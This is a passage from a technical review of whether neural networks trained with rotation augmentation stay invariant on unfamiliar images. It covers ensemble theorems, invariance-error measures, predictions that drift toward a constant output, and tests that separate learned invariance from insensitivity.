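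Real digits don't form neat circles, so applying the formula required averaging parts of the kernel first. The formula still matched the kernel's exact predictions well for pairs of digits and roughly matched the behaviour of trained networks of ordinary width. With ten classes, the comparison used only 13 original images per class because the exact calculation required too much computation to include more.

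The formula also reproduces the benefit of built-in invariance. In a convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions and has no subsampling, all shifted versions of an image are equally similar to any given other image. Some of the λ values are then zero, so the average of 1/λ becomes infinite and the error falls to zero. On rotated digits, the same network had low but non-zero errors, and the formula was less accurate. Perin and Deny suspect that small parts of a digit look alike at different angles, which would help a network that averages over positions.

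Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not already built into their architecture. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, because their theory assumes that the kernel never changes, whereas networks of ordinary width can develop new features during training. Perin and Deny acknowledge that such networks might learn symmetries on other datasets. The results for new objects in Transforms-2D suggest that some networks do learn something reusable. These results and Perin and Deny's do not refute each other, because the former concern invariant representations of new objects and the latter concern correct labels for missing poses.

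### Why the ensemble theorem does not cover one network

The same kernel theory gives a much more favorable result when the training set contains every transformed version of every image. Gerken and Kessel used it to prove that the average output of infinitely many infinitely wide networks is then exactly symmetric on every input. The proof also assumes squared-error loss and a finite set of transformations, such as quarter turns.

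For invariance in a fully connected network, the argument is short. The average output F has the form

F(x) = k(x, X) M Y

where k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and all the training images, Y lists their labels, and M is a matrix that depends on the training images and the training time but not on x. Turning two images by the same angle leaves their similarity unchanged. The similarity between a turned test image and a training image therefore equals the similarity between the original test image and that training image turned back. Full augmentation means that the turned-back image is also in the training set, with the same label. Turning x only puts the list of similarities in a different order, and this has no effect on the result because M and Y have the same symmetry.

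This argument does not require x to resemble the training images, but it requires complete orbits. It fails in Perin and Deny's experiment because rotating a training set that lacks upright 5s does not give back the same set.

A single network has an additional term. If f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, then in the infinite-width theory its trained output is

f(x) = F(x) + f₀(x) − k(x, X) M f₀(X)

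On the training images, the last two terms cancel as training proceeds, so the output approaches the correct labels. On other images they generally don't cancel, and the random function f₀ need not be symmetric. These terms average to zero over many random initializations, so the ensemble is symmetric even though its members are not. Finite-width networks deviate further from the formula because their kernels change during training.

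*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* gives another explanation, which doesn't depend on infinite width. With left-right flips, every set of starting weights has an equally likely mirrored set, and the mirrored network treats an image as the original network treats its reflection. Full augmentation preserves this pairing during training. If one network returns 0.9 for a picture and 0.6 for its reflection, the mirrored network returns 0.6 and 0.9, so their average is 0.75 for both images. A single network can still give different outputs for the two. The pairing also requires an architecture that allows the mirrored weights, which an irregularly shaped filter may not.

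*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves that, at infinite width and for squared-error loss, an ensemble of ordinary networks trained with augmentation has the same average output as an ensemble of networks with the symmetry built in, apart from small corrections that depend on the learning rate.

### Finite ensembles on unfamiliar images

Real ensembles have a limited number of members, so some asymmetry remains. In Gerken and Kessel's bound, the number of networks needed grows with the variance of their outputs and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many networks. The variance may be larger on unfamiliar images, where the training data constrain the networks less.

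To test the theorem, they trained networks on rotated Fashion-MNIST clothing and measured how often the networks gave a rotated MNIST digit the same class as the unrotated one. The table gives the percentage of orientations with the same prediction, including the unrotated image. All three methods used about the same number of parameters.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
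| Augmentation, single network | 85 | 84 | 80 |
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| Built-in rotation invariance | 100 | 96 | 94 |

The ensemble was much more consistent than the single network and about as consistent as the built-in design, which was only approximately invariant to rotations other than quarter turns. The single network's predictions were fairly stable on these unfamiliar images, but the comparison included no network trained without augmentation, so it doesn't show how much of that stability came from augmentation.

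The difference was larger in a physics problem, where fully connected networks predicted the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees does not change its energy. On inputs far outside the training range, rotating the grid changed the output of individual networks by about 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for the average output of a large ensemble of wide networks.

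A network's predictions can also agree because it assigns nearly every unfamiliar image to the same class. To avoid this when they trained ensembles on images of bowel tissue, Gerken and Kessel constructed unfamiliar test inputs for which the untrained ensemble gave confident predictions spread across the classes. The ensembles were again more consistent than their members, even with only five networks.

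Training many networks takes a lot of compute. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) studies a substitute that needs less. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points late in one training run to make a single network. Near the end of training, the weights move around a good solution partly at random, so averaging removes some of the random asymmetry. On five image datasets with rotations, the averaged networks became more symmetric, and the theory predicts a larger gain in symmetry than the general improvement in performance would produce. But the paper defines symmetry over the distribution of the augmented training data, so its theory gives no guarantee for images from distant domains.

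## Rotation invariance measured on increasingly distant images

Kvinge and colleagues tested whether rotation invariance learned on digits carries over to noisy digits, unfamiliar characters and photographs. They measured invariance in the representation and in the softmax output, and the networks ranked very differently on the two measures. Untrained networks were the least invariant in the representation but the most invariant in the softmax output.

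### Networks and test images

The comparison used ten ordinary convolutional networks, ten rotation-equivariant networks and ten untrained ones. The ordinary networks had six blocks, each with a convolution, a normalisation step, a nonlinearity and pooling, followed by a final linear layer. The equivariant networks had a similar structure, but their layers were designed to respond consistently to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Both groups trained for 2,000 steps on randomly rotated digits from 0 to 8, and all 20 networks classified more than 98% of the test digits correctly. The untrained networks had the ordinary design and random weights.

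The team measured invariance on digits and on the following unfamiliar images.

| Test images | Difference from the training digits |
|---|---|
| Noisy digits, six levels | A random amount added to each pixel, between 0 and a limit of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 |
| Blurred digits | A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
| Inverted digits | Light and dark swapped |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters, dark on a light background |
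| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles, converted to greyscale |

Kvinge and colleagues generally assume that noisier images are further from the training data. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, and this noise can only make them brighter. The blur is mild, but the highest level of noise adds 0.6 on average, which makes the black background much lighter as well as speckled.

The other test sets are harder to rank by distance. Inverted digits keep the familiar shapes but change almost every pixel, and they look more like Omniglot than ordinary digits do. Rotation also alters some images more than others. It changes many pixels in a detailed picture but none in a uniform grey disc. Comparing two networks on the same images is therefore safer than comparing one network's errors on two kinds of image.

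### Two ways to measure the error

Kvinge and colleagues call their family of measures the G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED, where G is the set of transformations. When the output should not change at all, the G-EED is an invariance error. They used two main versions. Let h(x) be a network's representation of image x, p(x) its softmax output, and h̄(x) and p̄(x) the averages of these over the eight rotations of x. Then

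representation error = (1/M) × average of ‖h(gx) − h̄(x)‖

softmax error = average of KL(p(gx), p̄(x))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and M is the average distance between the representations of different images. The team calculated each error from 50 images and M from 200.

Dividing by M removes the arbitrary scale of the representations, which a network can stretch without changing any prediction if its final layer compensates.

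For unfamiliar images, the researchers calculated M from those images instead of the digits. They had in mind someone using a trained network to sort new kinds of images by the distances between their representations. For that use, two versions of a new character should be closer to each other than to other new characters, and distances between digits don't matter. Calculating M this way also guards against one kind of false invariance. If a network maps all photographs to a small region, the distances between rotated versions shrink, but so does M, and the ratio can stay the same.

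The softmax error doesn't need this correction for scale, because such stretching leaves the probabilities unchanged. But because the error isn't divided by the spread between images, it is low both when a network handles rotation well and when the network gives nearly the same probabilities to every image.

### Opposite rankings

| Measure | Most invariant | Second | Least invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
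| Representation error | Equivariant | Ordinary, trained | Untrained |
| Softmax error | Untrained | Equivariant | Ordinary, trained |

The trained ordinary networks' representations were almost as invariant as those of the equivariant networks, and both were much more invariant than those of the untrained networks, even on unfamiliar images. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that augmentation teaches a network some rotation-invariant features that remain useful on other data, though they call the generalisation mild. At the softmax output, however, the untrained networks were far more invariant than either trained group.

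The paper presents these results mainly as plots, with 95% confidence intervals over the ten networks in each group to show how much the results vary with the starting weights. Fifty images is a small sample, but the team found that using more did not substantially change the results. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much invariance the networks lost between digits and photographs.

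The experiment did not include networks trained only on upright digits, so the gap between trained and untrained networks could come from augmentation or from training in general. Training might, for example, push the representations of different images further apart, which would raise M and lower the error even if the versions of each image moved no closer together.

Other experiments make augmentation the more likely cause. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training on ImageNet without augmentation made networks less invariant to rotation than they were with random weights. Speicher and colleagues did include networks trained without the transformation in their Transforms-2D experiments. The networks trained with it kept part of their advantage on distant images.

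Kvinge and colleagues advise that equivariant architectures may be the safer choice where invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely. Their results support this, since the equivariant networks did better than the trained ordinary networks on both measures. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, similarly warns that learned equivariance is approximate and may fail on out-of-distribution data, but it notes that augmentation can work very well in practice.

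### Distance and direction

The two trained groups swapped order when the researchers compared representations by cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. By this measure, after normalisation, the ordinary networks were more invariant than the equivariant ones on digits, and the plots for unfamiliar images show the same reversal.

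Much of the change comes from the normalisation. For cosine similarity, the error is

−(average similarity to the orbit average) / (average similarity between different images)

and a lower number again means more invariance. Suppose one network has a similarity of 0.95 within orbits and 0.5 between images, so its error is −1.9. Another has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, so its error is −3. The second network counts as more invariant although its orbits are less compact, because it separates different images better.

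Without normalisation, the equivariant networks were more invariant than the ordinary ones on digits, and the two were often similar on unfamiliar images. Kvinge and colleagues infer from this that the ordinary networks had learned to separate the orbits of different images better, rather than to make each orbit more compact. They also suggest that exact equivariance, which constrains both the length and direction of a representation, may be poorly suited to a measure that ignores length.

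Vector length can also affect measurements of invariance to other transformations. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on images of synthetic three-dimensional objects and tested them on new classes. The networks looked less invariant by Euclidean distance than by cosine similarity. Biscione and Bowers explain that changes in brightness or contrast can alter the size of a network's internal values, which affects Euclidean distance but not cosine similarity.

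The choice of measure also mattered when Kvinge and colleagues trained four architectures to classify ships in overhead images. Networks that started from random weights had more rotation-invariant representations, by Euclidean distance, than networks that started from ImageNet weights. The softmax results were less clear. The networks with ImageNet weights tended to be slightly more accurate, so a more invariant network is not necessarily a better classifier.

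In a test with mirror images, however, a ResNet trained with SimCLR was the most invariant network by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. SimCLR directly rewards similar representations for altered versions of the same image.

### Invariance in the hidden layers

In an equivariant network, the responses in each layer rotate with the image until pooling removes the orientation. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn to do the same. They compared each channel, the grid of responses that one filter produces, before and after rotating the image, correcting for the rotation.

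By this measure, training did not make the ordinary networks more equivariant, although it did make their representations and softmax outputs more invariant. The researchers conclude that ordinary networks acquire their invariance mainly in the final layers. In AlexNet networks trained on digits, they also found no sign that augmentation had created filters that were rotated copies of one another.

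This test can detect only a simple form of equivariance, in which every channel turns exactly as the image does. Schlesinger and colleagues show that it would miss the equivariance of a Sobel filter that detects changes in brightness from left to right. After a half turn, light-to-dark edges become dark-to-light edges, so the filter's responses change sign as well as position. No information is lost, but a measure that checks only for turned responses would report a large error. Their alternative tests whether the original and rotated responses determine each other exactly, whatever rule connects them. On every possible four-by-four black-and-white image, the Sobel filter scored a perfect 1 for half turns and 0.195 for quarter turns.

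Broader measures do detect learned equivariance in hidden layers. *SEIS* uses a measure that allows any linear relation between the original and transformed responses. Augmentation with small rotations, shifts and size changes raised this equivariance score in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 from about 0.45 to 0.62. Ordinary networks may therefore learn to handle rotation in earlier layers in ways that a channel-by-channel comparison can't detect. Neither result shows whether that ability carries over to distant images.

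### From digits to greyscale photographs in numbers

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* tests a similar change of domain. It trains ensembles of 1,000 small networks on digits with random quarter turns, then tests each ensemble's average output on digits and on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how many of the four orientations received the same class as the unrotated image, and the approximate divergence between the class probabilities for different orientations. The divergences are converted from logarithms.

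| Ensemble | Same class, digits | Same class, photographs | Divergence, digits | Divergence, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric filters | 3.97 | 3.89 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Asymmetric filters, symmetric starting weights | 3.96 | 3.82 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| Asymmetric filters, ordinary starting weights | 3.91 | 3.66 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

An asymmetric filter covers an irregular patch of pixels, so the architecture cannot represent the filter's rotated version. Ensembles with such filters still usually predicted the same class in every orientation. On photographs, the number of matching orientations fell by only 2 to 6%, while the divergence rose roughly eight- to tenfold. The predicted classes alone would therefore suggest that almost all the invariance had survived, but the probabilities show a clear loss.

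Measuring predicted classes also changes the result for untrained networks. The ensembles were least consistent before training, the opposite of what Kvinge and colleagues found for single networks using the softmax error. The paper's explanation is that small changes can alter the prediction when a network's outputs are random. If two classes have almost equal probabilities, a tiny change can reverse their order while barely affecting the divergence.

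These figures describe averages of many networks, which are usually more symmetric than the individual networks, so they probably understate how much invariance a single network loses. They also include no ensemble trained without augmentation, so they do not show how much of the remaining consistency came from augmentation.

### Insensitivity in untrained and trained networks

Kvinge and colleagues suspect that untrained networks have a low softmax error because their output depends little on the input. These networks can still have a high normalised error, because rotating an image can move its representation far compared with the distance between the representations of different images, even when both distances are too small to change the class probabilities much.

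Evidence from other untrained networks supports this explanation. Biscione and Bowers compared an untrained VGG11's representations of an object before and after a transformation. The similarity was high, but so was the similarity between representations of different objects, and the apparent invariance disappeared once they corrected for this.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, proved that the structure of an untrained network can lead it to assign every input to the same class. The effect depends on the network's depth, activation functions and pooling, and on how the images are prepared. A network's random weights make some class scores higher than others for all images, and each score also varies from image to image. According to *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025), if the fixed differences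 between classes are much larger than the variation between images, the same class gets the highest score for almost every image.

These results show that untrained networks can be insensitive, but they don't show that the networks Kvinge and colleagues used were. The bias varies with the architecture, and their networks included normalisation layers, whose position can affect it. They could have checked directly by comparing the softmax outputs for different images, as they did with the representations when they calculated M.

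The evidence that trained networks are insensitive is even weaker. Kvinge and colleagues say only that insensitivity could explain apparent invariance on images from a completely different domain. A trained network might become insensitive if its predictions approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs, but this experiment did not test that. Both trained groups also had a higher softmax error than the untrained networks, so their outputs responded to rotation.

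The trained networks' low representation error is harder to attribute to a general loss of sensitivity, because shrinking all distances by the same factor leaves the normalised error unchanged. But a selective loss could still produce a low error. Suppose a network trained on digits responds to little in a photograph except its overall brightness. Photographs differ in brightness, so M would be reasonably large, while rotation would hardly change the representation. The network would look highly invariant even though its representation contained almost nothing that distinguishes a cat from a truck.

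## Predictions that approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often approach a constant output, which one can calculate from the training labels alone. This is a reason to expect trained networks to become insensitive to very unfamiliar images.

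### The optimal constant solution

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the output that would then give the lowest average training loss:

OCS = the output c that minimises (1/N) × the sum of L(c, yᵢ) over all N training examples

where L is the loss and yᵢ is the label of example i.

Take a classifier with ten classes that are equally common in the training data. Its loss on an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. If the constant output gives the classes probabilities c₁ to c₁₀, the average loss is

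−(1/10) × (log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log c₁₀)

Among probabilities that add up to 1, the loss is lowest when they are all equal. The OCS is therefore 10% for every class, with a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. Raising one class to 19% and lowering each of the others to 9% increases the loss to 2.33. If some classes are more common than others, the OCS matches their frequencies, so it gives "cat" 50% when half of the training images show cats.

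The OCS depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average training label. Some networks predict a bell curve over possible values, such as the possible ages of a person in a photo. Their OCS is the bell curve with the mean and variance of all the training labels, which is usually much wider than the curve for a familiar face.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward for each of several actions. Naming one of ten classes earns 1 if the class is right and −4 if it is wrong, and abstaining earns 0. A class chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining.

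### From corrupted photographs to sketches

The team tested whether predictions move towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) on eight image and text datasets, with five training runs for each. The image models were ResNets and similar convolutional networks, many of them trained with ordinary augmentation, such as random crops and flips for CIFAR-10.

The researchers estimated how unfamiliar a test set was by fitting a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The classifier used the representations of a separate ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

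A high score does not always mean that the test images are difficult. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set could consist entirely of images that resemble the training images but all share one particular feature. If the training photographs show dogs in all weathers and the test photographs show them only in snow, the two sets are easy to tell apart, even though the network was trained on plenty of snowy photographs. The score also can't exceed 1, so it can't rank several test sets that are all easy to distinguish from the training data.

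For classifiers, the distance from the OCS is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p(x), c)

where p(x) is the softmax output for image x and c is the OCS. With ten balanced classes it runs from 0, when all the classes are equally likely, to 2.30, when one class has all the probability. Kang and colleagues note that comparing test sets in this way makes sense only if they contain roughly the same mix of classes.

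On CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS) when the out-of-distribution (OOD) score was higher. The trend was similar for the other losses and for text. Each plotted point is an average over a whole test set, so some individual images may still have received confident predictions.

On unfamiliar images, the predicted bell curves became wider, and the predicted rewards for naming a class approached −3.5 instead of 0. These results are evidence against the simpler explanation that the networks' outputs merely shrank towards zero. That explanation would be enough for a classifier alone, since its class probabilities become equal when all the logits shrink towards zero. Because the predicted rewards approached −3.5, the reward network abstained more and more often as the researchers added noise to pictures of cars. An ordinary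 classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining is never the correct answer in its training data.

### Why the image loses its influence

A network layer computes Wφ + b, where φ is the vector from the previous layer, W contains the weights, and b is the bias, a learned vector that does not depend on the image. Training images tend to produce φ in the few directions to which W responds most strongly, while unfamiliar images produce φ partly in other directions, where W responds weakly.

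Suppose W is the single row (2, 2) and b is 0.5. The vector (3, 3) gives 12.5. The vector (3, −3) is just as long but gives 0.5, which is the bias alone. If this happens to some degree at every layer, the part of the signal that comes from the image shrinks with each layer, and the biases determine most of the output.

Kang and colleagues tested each part of this explanation on networks trained on upright digits and clean CIFAR-10 images, using digits rotated by increasing angles and images with increasing noise. In the later layers, the size of Wφ fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more with each successive layer. The share of φ in the strongest directions of W also fell. The researchers then calculated what the network would output if one of its last layers received only zeros, so that only the biases determined the result. This output was close to the OCS for both classifiers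 and reward networks.

The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. This is good evidence that the shrinking and the constant predictions occur together. A more direct test of cause would be to restore Wφ to its usual size and check whether the predictions move away from the constant.

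### What the theorem assumes

Kang and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, no biases, and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. Training uses an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and must end at the smallest weights that still give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

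In a sufficiently deep and wide network, such a solution has weight matrices close to rank one, so each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction. The theorem concerns unfamiliar inputs whose vectors, at some layer, have an average length of at most ε along that direction. Up to a constant factor, it gives

average size of the output ≤ C₀ × (ε + r)

where C₀ limits how much the layers together can magnify a vector, and r is a remainder that arises because the matrices are only approximately rank one.

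The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that ε is small. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar images usually do not lie along the favoured direction because training never adjusts the network for them, and their measurements support this. But an unfamiliar image that does lie along that direction can produce a large output.

The remainder also weakens the bound. For a network with L layers, the published formula is r = C₂^(−1/L) × √((L + 1)/L), where C₂ is a constant. As the network gets deeper, r approaches 1, which is also the smallest output that the setting guarantees on training examples. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that outputs are smaller on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. An intermediate line of the proof contains a smaller remainder that approaches 0, so a tighter bound may be possible.

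A separate result covers a network whose only bias is added at the end. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the OCS if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which the proof does not guarantee. The theory also leaves out normalisation layers and problems with more than two classes, so the evidence for constant predictions in ordinary image classifiers is mainly experimental.

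### From a constant output to a low invariance error

If the outputs for an image x and its transformed version gx are both close to the same constant, they must be close to each other. The mathematics is exact, but applying it here is an inference from the findings of Kang and colleagues, who did not measure invariance.

One way to show this uses the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. It is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that share no possible class. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the divergence:

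TV(p(x), c) ≤ √(KL(p(x), c) / 2)

Suppose the outputs for x and gx each have a divergence of 0.02 from the constant c. Each then has a total variation distance of at most √0.01, or 0.1, from c. By the triangle inequality, going from one output to the other is never further than going by way of c, so

TV(p(x), p(gx)) ≤ TV(p(x), c) + TV(c, p(gx)) ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

The same limit would apply if gx were a picture of something else instead of a rotated copy of x. If the outputs for a frog, an upside-down frog and a truck are all this close to the constant, the same limit holds for how much the output changes when the frog is turned over and when a truck replaces it.

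There is an even simpler relation for the softmax error of Kvinge and colleagues, which compares the output for each rotated version with the orbit average p̄(x). For any constant c,

average of KL(p(gx), c) = average of KL(p(gx), p̄(x)) + KL(p̄(x), c)

where the averages run over the orbit. The first term on the right is the softmax error for that image. The last term can't be negative, so the softmax error is never larger than the average divergence from the constant. If that divergence is 0.02 across all the rotated versions, the softmax error is at most 0.02, whether or not the network learned anything about rotation.

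The predicted class can still change when outputs are close to the OCS. With ten balanced classes, an output of 16.5% for one class and about 9.3% for each of the others has a divergence of 0.02 from the OCS. If the favoured class is "cat" for an upright picture and "ship" for the same picture upside down, the predicted class changes even though the total variation distance between the two outputs is only 0.07.

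The argument also requires every version of the image to be unfamiliar. When only some are, predictions that approach the constant raise the invariance error. This happened in Kang and colleagues' digit experiment, where the predictions for an upright 6 differed from the OCS but moved towards it as the digit turned. Rotation augmentation makes all the angles of a digit familiar, so this problem should mostly disappear on digits. On photographs, every angle may be equally unfamiliar to a digit network, and the error could then be low because all the predictions are near the constant, even if the learned invariance has not carried over.

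A network can look invariant on unfamiliar inputs after ordinary training because its predictions approach a constant. Untrained networks and networks trained with an invariance penalty can look invariant for related reasons. The normalised invariance error is less affected by this problem because it corrects for scale.

### Adversarial digits and noisy faces

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first involves adversarial digits, made by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. A classifier's predictions were further from the OCS for these images than for ordinary digits, although the OOD score was higher. The vectors inside the network were also larger at every layer. The researchers suggest that searching for harmful changes produces images that align unusually well with the weights.

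The other exception appeared without such a search, in networks trained to predict a person's age from a photograph. Blur moved their predictions towards the OCS and made their internal vectors smaller, while impulse noise moved the predictions away from the OCS and made the vectors larger. The networks predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture, which the noise resembles, as a sign of wrinkles.

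If that is right, distance from the training data is a poor guide on its own to whether predictions will approach a constant. It also matters whether the new images contain features the network learned to respond to. For example, a photograph of a fence may contain edges that resemble pen strokes, and a network trained on digits could respond to them strongly.

### High confidence far from the training data

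Five years earlier, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an increasingly large number α, it eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, at its own rate.

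Suppose the logits of two classes are 2α and α. The first class has a probability of 73% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 5. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every starting input, the probability of the top class approaches 100% as α grows, as long as no two classes have the same linear function apart from the constant. The signal from the image grows without limit here, so the biases stop mattering, whereas in Kang and colleagues' mechanism the signal shrinks and the biases dominate.

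The theorem does not directly apply to images because, as Hein and colleagues note, pixel values have a maximum. It also concerns scaling up those values, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image looks like. But valid images far from the training data can still produce very confident predictions, at least when someone constructs them for the purpose. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network gave one class a probability of 99.9%, which typically took a factor of 8.1, and then clipped every value to the permitted range. The network still gave one class a probability above 95% on 99.9% of the clipped images.

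Hein and colleagues also tested ordinary unfamiliar images. The table gives the average probability of the top class, which would be 10% if the predictions matched the OCS.

| Training data | Test images | Probability of top class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | New digits | 99.1 |
| | Handwritten letters | 82.1 |
| | Clothing | 65.4 |
| | Greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs | 49.2 |
| | Smoothed random noise | 46.3 |
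| CIFAR-10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9 |
| | House numbers | 80.0 |
| | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4 |
| | Classrooms | 73.8 |
| | Smoothed random noise | 82.5 |

Confidence was lower on every unfamiliar set than on new images of the familiar kind, which agrees with Kang and colleagues. The digit network's confidence also fell in roughly the expected order. But the CIFAR-10 network was more confident on smoothed noise than on photographs of other objects, so its predictions did not steadily approach the constant as the images became stranger.

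None of these averages is close to 10%. On greyscale photographs, the top class averages 49.2%, which implies an average divergence of at least 0.49 from the OCS. The argument from Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance between two such outputs only to 0.99, which is almost no limit. Kvinge and colleagues tested the same change from digits to greyscale photographs with different networks. Unless their networks came much closer to the constant than this one did, their closeness to it would not guarantee a low softmax error.

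Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, regard the two results as correct in different settings. They point out that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit, that normalisation layers restrict a network's internal values, and that the output for a distant input with many dimensions may depend on little but the biases. They expect outputs to grow without limit mainly in networks that predict an unrestricted number and have no normalisation. The point about softmax explains less than the others, because softmax still allows a probability of 100%, which Hein and colleagues proved can happen.

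Researchers can also change the behaviour deliberately. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability provably dominates far from the training data. Hein and colleagues used a simpler method: they trained the network to give every class the same probability on random noise. The digit network then gave its top class a probability of only 10.5% on greyscale photographs, while its error rate on digits rose from 0.51% to 0.74%.

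That network's top probability of 10.5% limits its average divergence from the OCS to about 0.05. If rotated photographs receive equally low confidence, the softmax error on them can't exceed about 0.05 either. The network would then look highly invariant to rotation on photographs because its training had made its predictions nearly independent of their content.

### How far the effect extends

A more recent paper, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025), confirms that extrapolation depends on the architecture. It studies infinitely wide, fully connected networks with and without layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. Without layer normalisation, for some training sets, the output averaged over random starting weights grows without limit on distant inputs. With layer normalisation at just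 one point anywhere in the network, this average stays within a fixed limit for every input. In experiments where the input was a single number, ordinary networks continued their last trend in a straight line, while those with layer normalisation levelled off.

A bounded output can still be far from the OCS. For example, logits of 10 and 0 are bounded but give a very confident prediction. Ziomek and colleagues connect their theory to Kang and colleagues' finding through the number of input dimensions. When inputs have very many dimensions and are not too large, the kernel that describes an infinitely wide ReLU network is almost constant. They add that outputs are also less likely to grow without bound in this case, because most pairs of training inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions. It is doubtful that raw photographs meet this condition, because their pixel values are never negative,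 so they all point in broadly similar directions until one subtracts an average image.

More evidence is available on the size of the representation, but it is mixed. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that familiar images consistently produced larger features than unfamiliar ones across the architectures and datasets it tested. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that a CIFAR-10 network's representations of house numbers clustered near zero. But *GEODE* (2026) found that, after ordinary training, feature sizes for CIFAR-10 overlapped with those for the similar photographs in CIFAR-100. Shrinking features are thus a weak explanation for apparent invariance on images that closely resemble the training data.

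*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives theoretical support for shrinking in networks trained until neural collapse, a state in which the representations of each class's training images gather at a single point. With weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero, its analysis predicts that representations of out-of-distribution classes eventually shrink to zero. It also shows that the average output over such a class gives every label the same probability. Individual outputs can still vary, because with ten labels, ten images each confidently assigned a different label would have the same average.

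The strongest contrary evidence comes from large ImageNet models. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared the size of representations for ImageNet photographs, photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, and artificial images such as noise. The unfamiliar photographs often had larger representations than the ImageNet ones, in models with or without extra pretraining, while the artificial images tended to have smaller ones. Müller and Hein attribute some earlier reports of small representations to simple networks and very long training.

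These results do not fully contradict Kang and colleagues, who measured Wφ, the feature vector after multiplication by the weights. A large φ can still give a small Wφ if it points mostly in directions that W maps to near zero. The test images also differ, since ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch show familiar objects in new styles, while Müller and Hein used photographs of new objects. Still, a modern network's features don't necessarily shrink when an image is unfamiliar. Smaller features are more likely on noise and plain artificial images than on natural photographs, so a low softmax error on random patterns deserves more suspicion than the same error on photographs of new objects.

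## Tests that separate learned invariance from insensitivity

A low invariance error can mislead. Suppose we run photographs through two networks trained on rotated digits. For each network, we measure the average distance between the representations of two rotated versions of the same photograph, and between the representations of two different photographs.

| Network | Same photograph, two angles | Different photographs | Normalised error |
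|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.91 |

Network B responds weakly to every change in the image. Its raw error is a tenth of A's, which makes it look much more invariant, but rotating a photograph changes B's representation almost as much as replacing the photograph with another one.

A's low ratio is better evidence of invariance, but it does not show that augmentation produced the invariance. The same architecture might give this ratio before any training, or after training only on upright digits. A might also respond only to something trivial, such as a photograph's overall brightness. Ruling out these possibilities requires other comparisons.

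### When the ratio breaks down

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) calculates a similar ratio for each internal value of a network, dividing its variance across transformations by its variance across images. If a value never changes, both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. The paper sets it to 1 as a compromise, because such a value is of no use to the network. If a value changes with the transformation but is the same for all images, the ratio is infinite.

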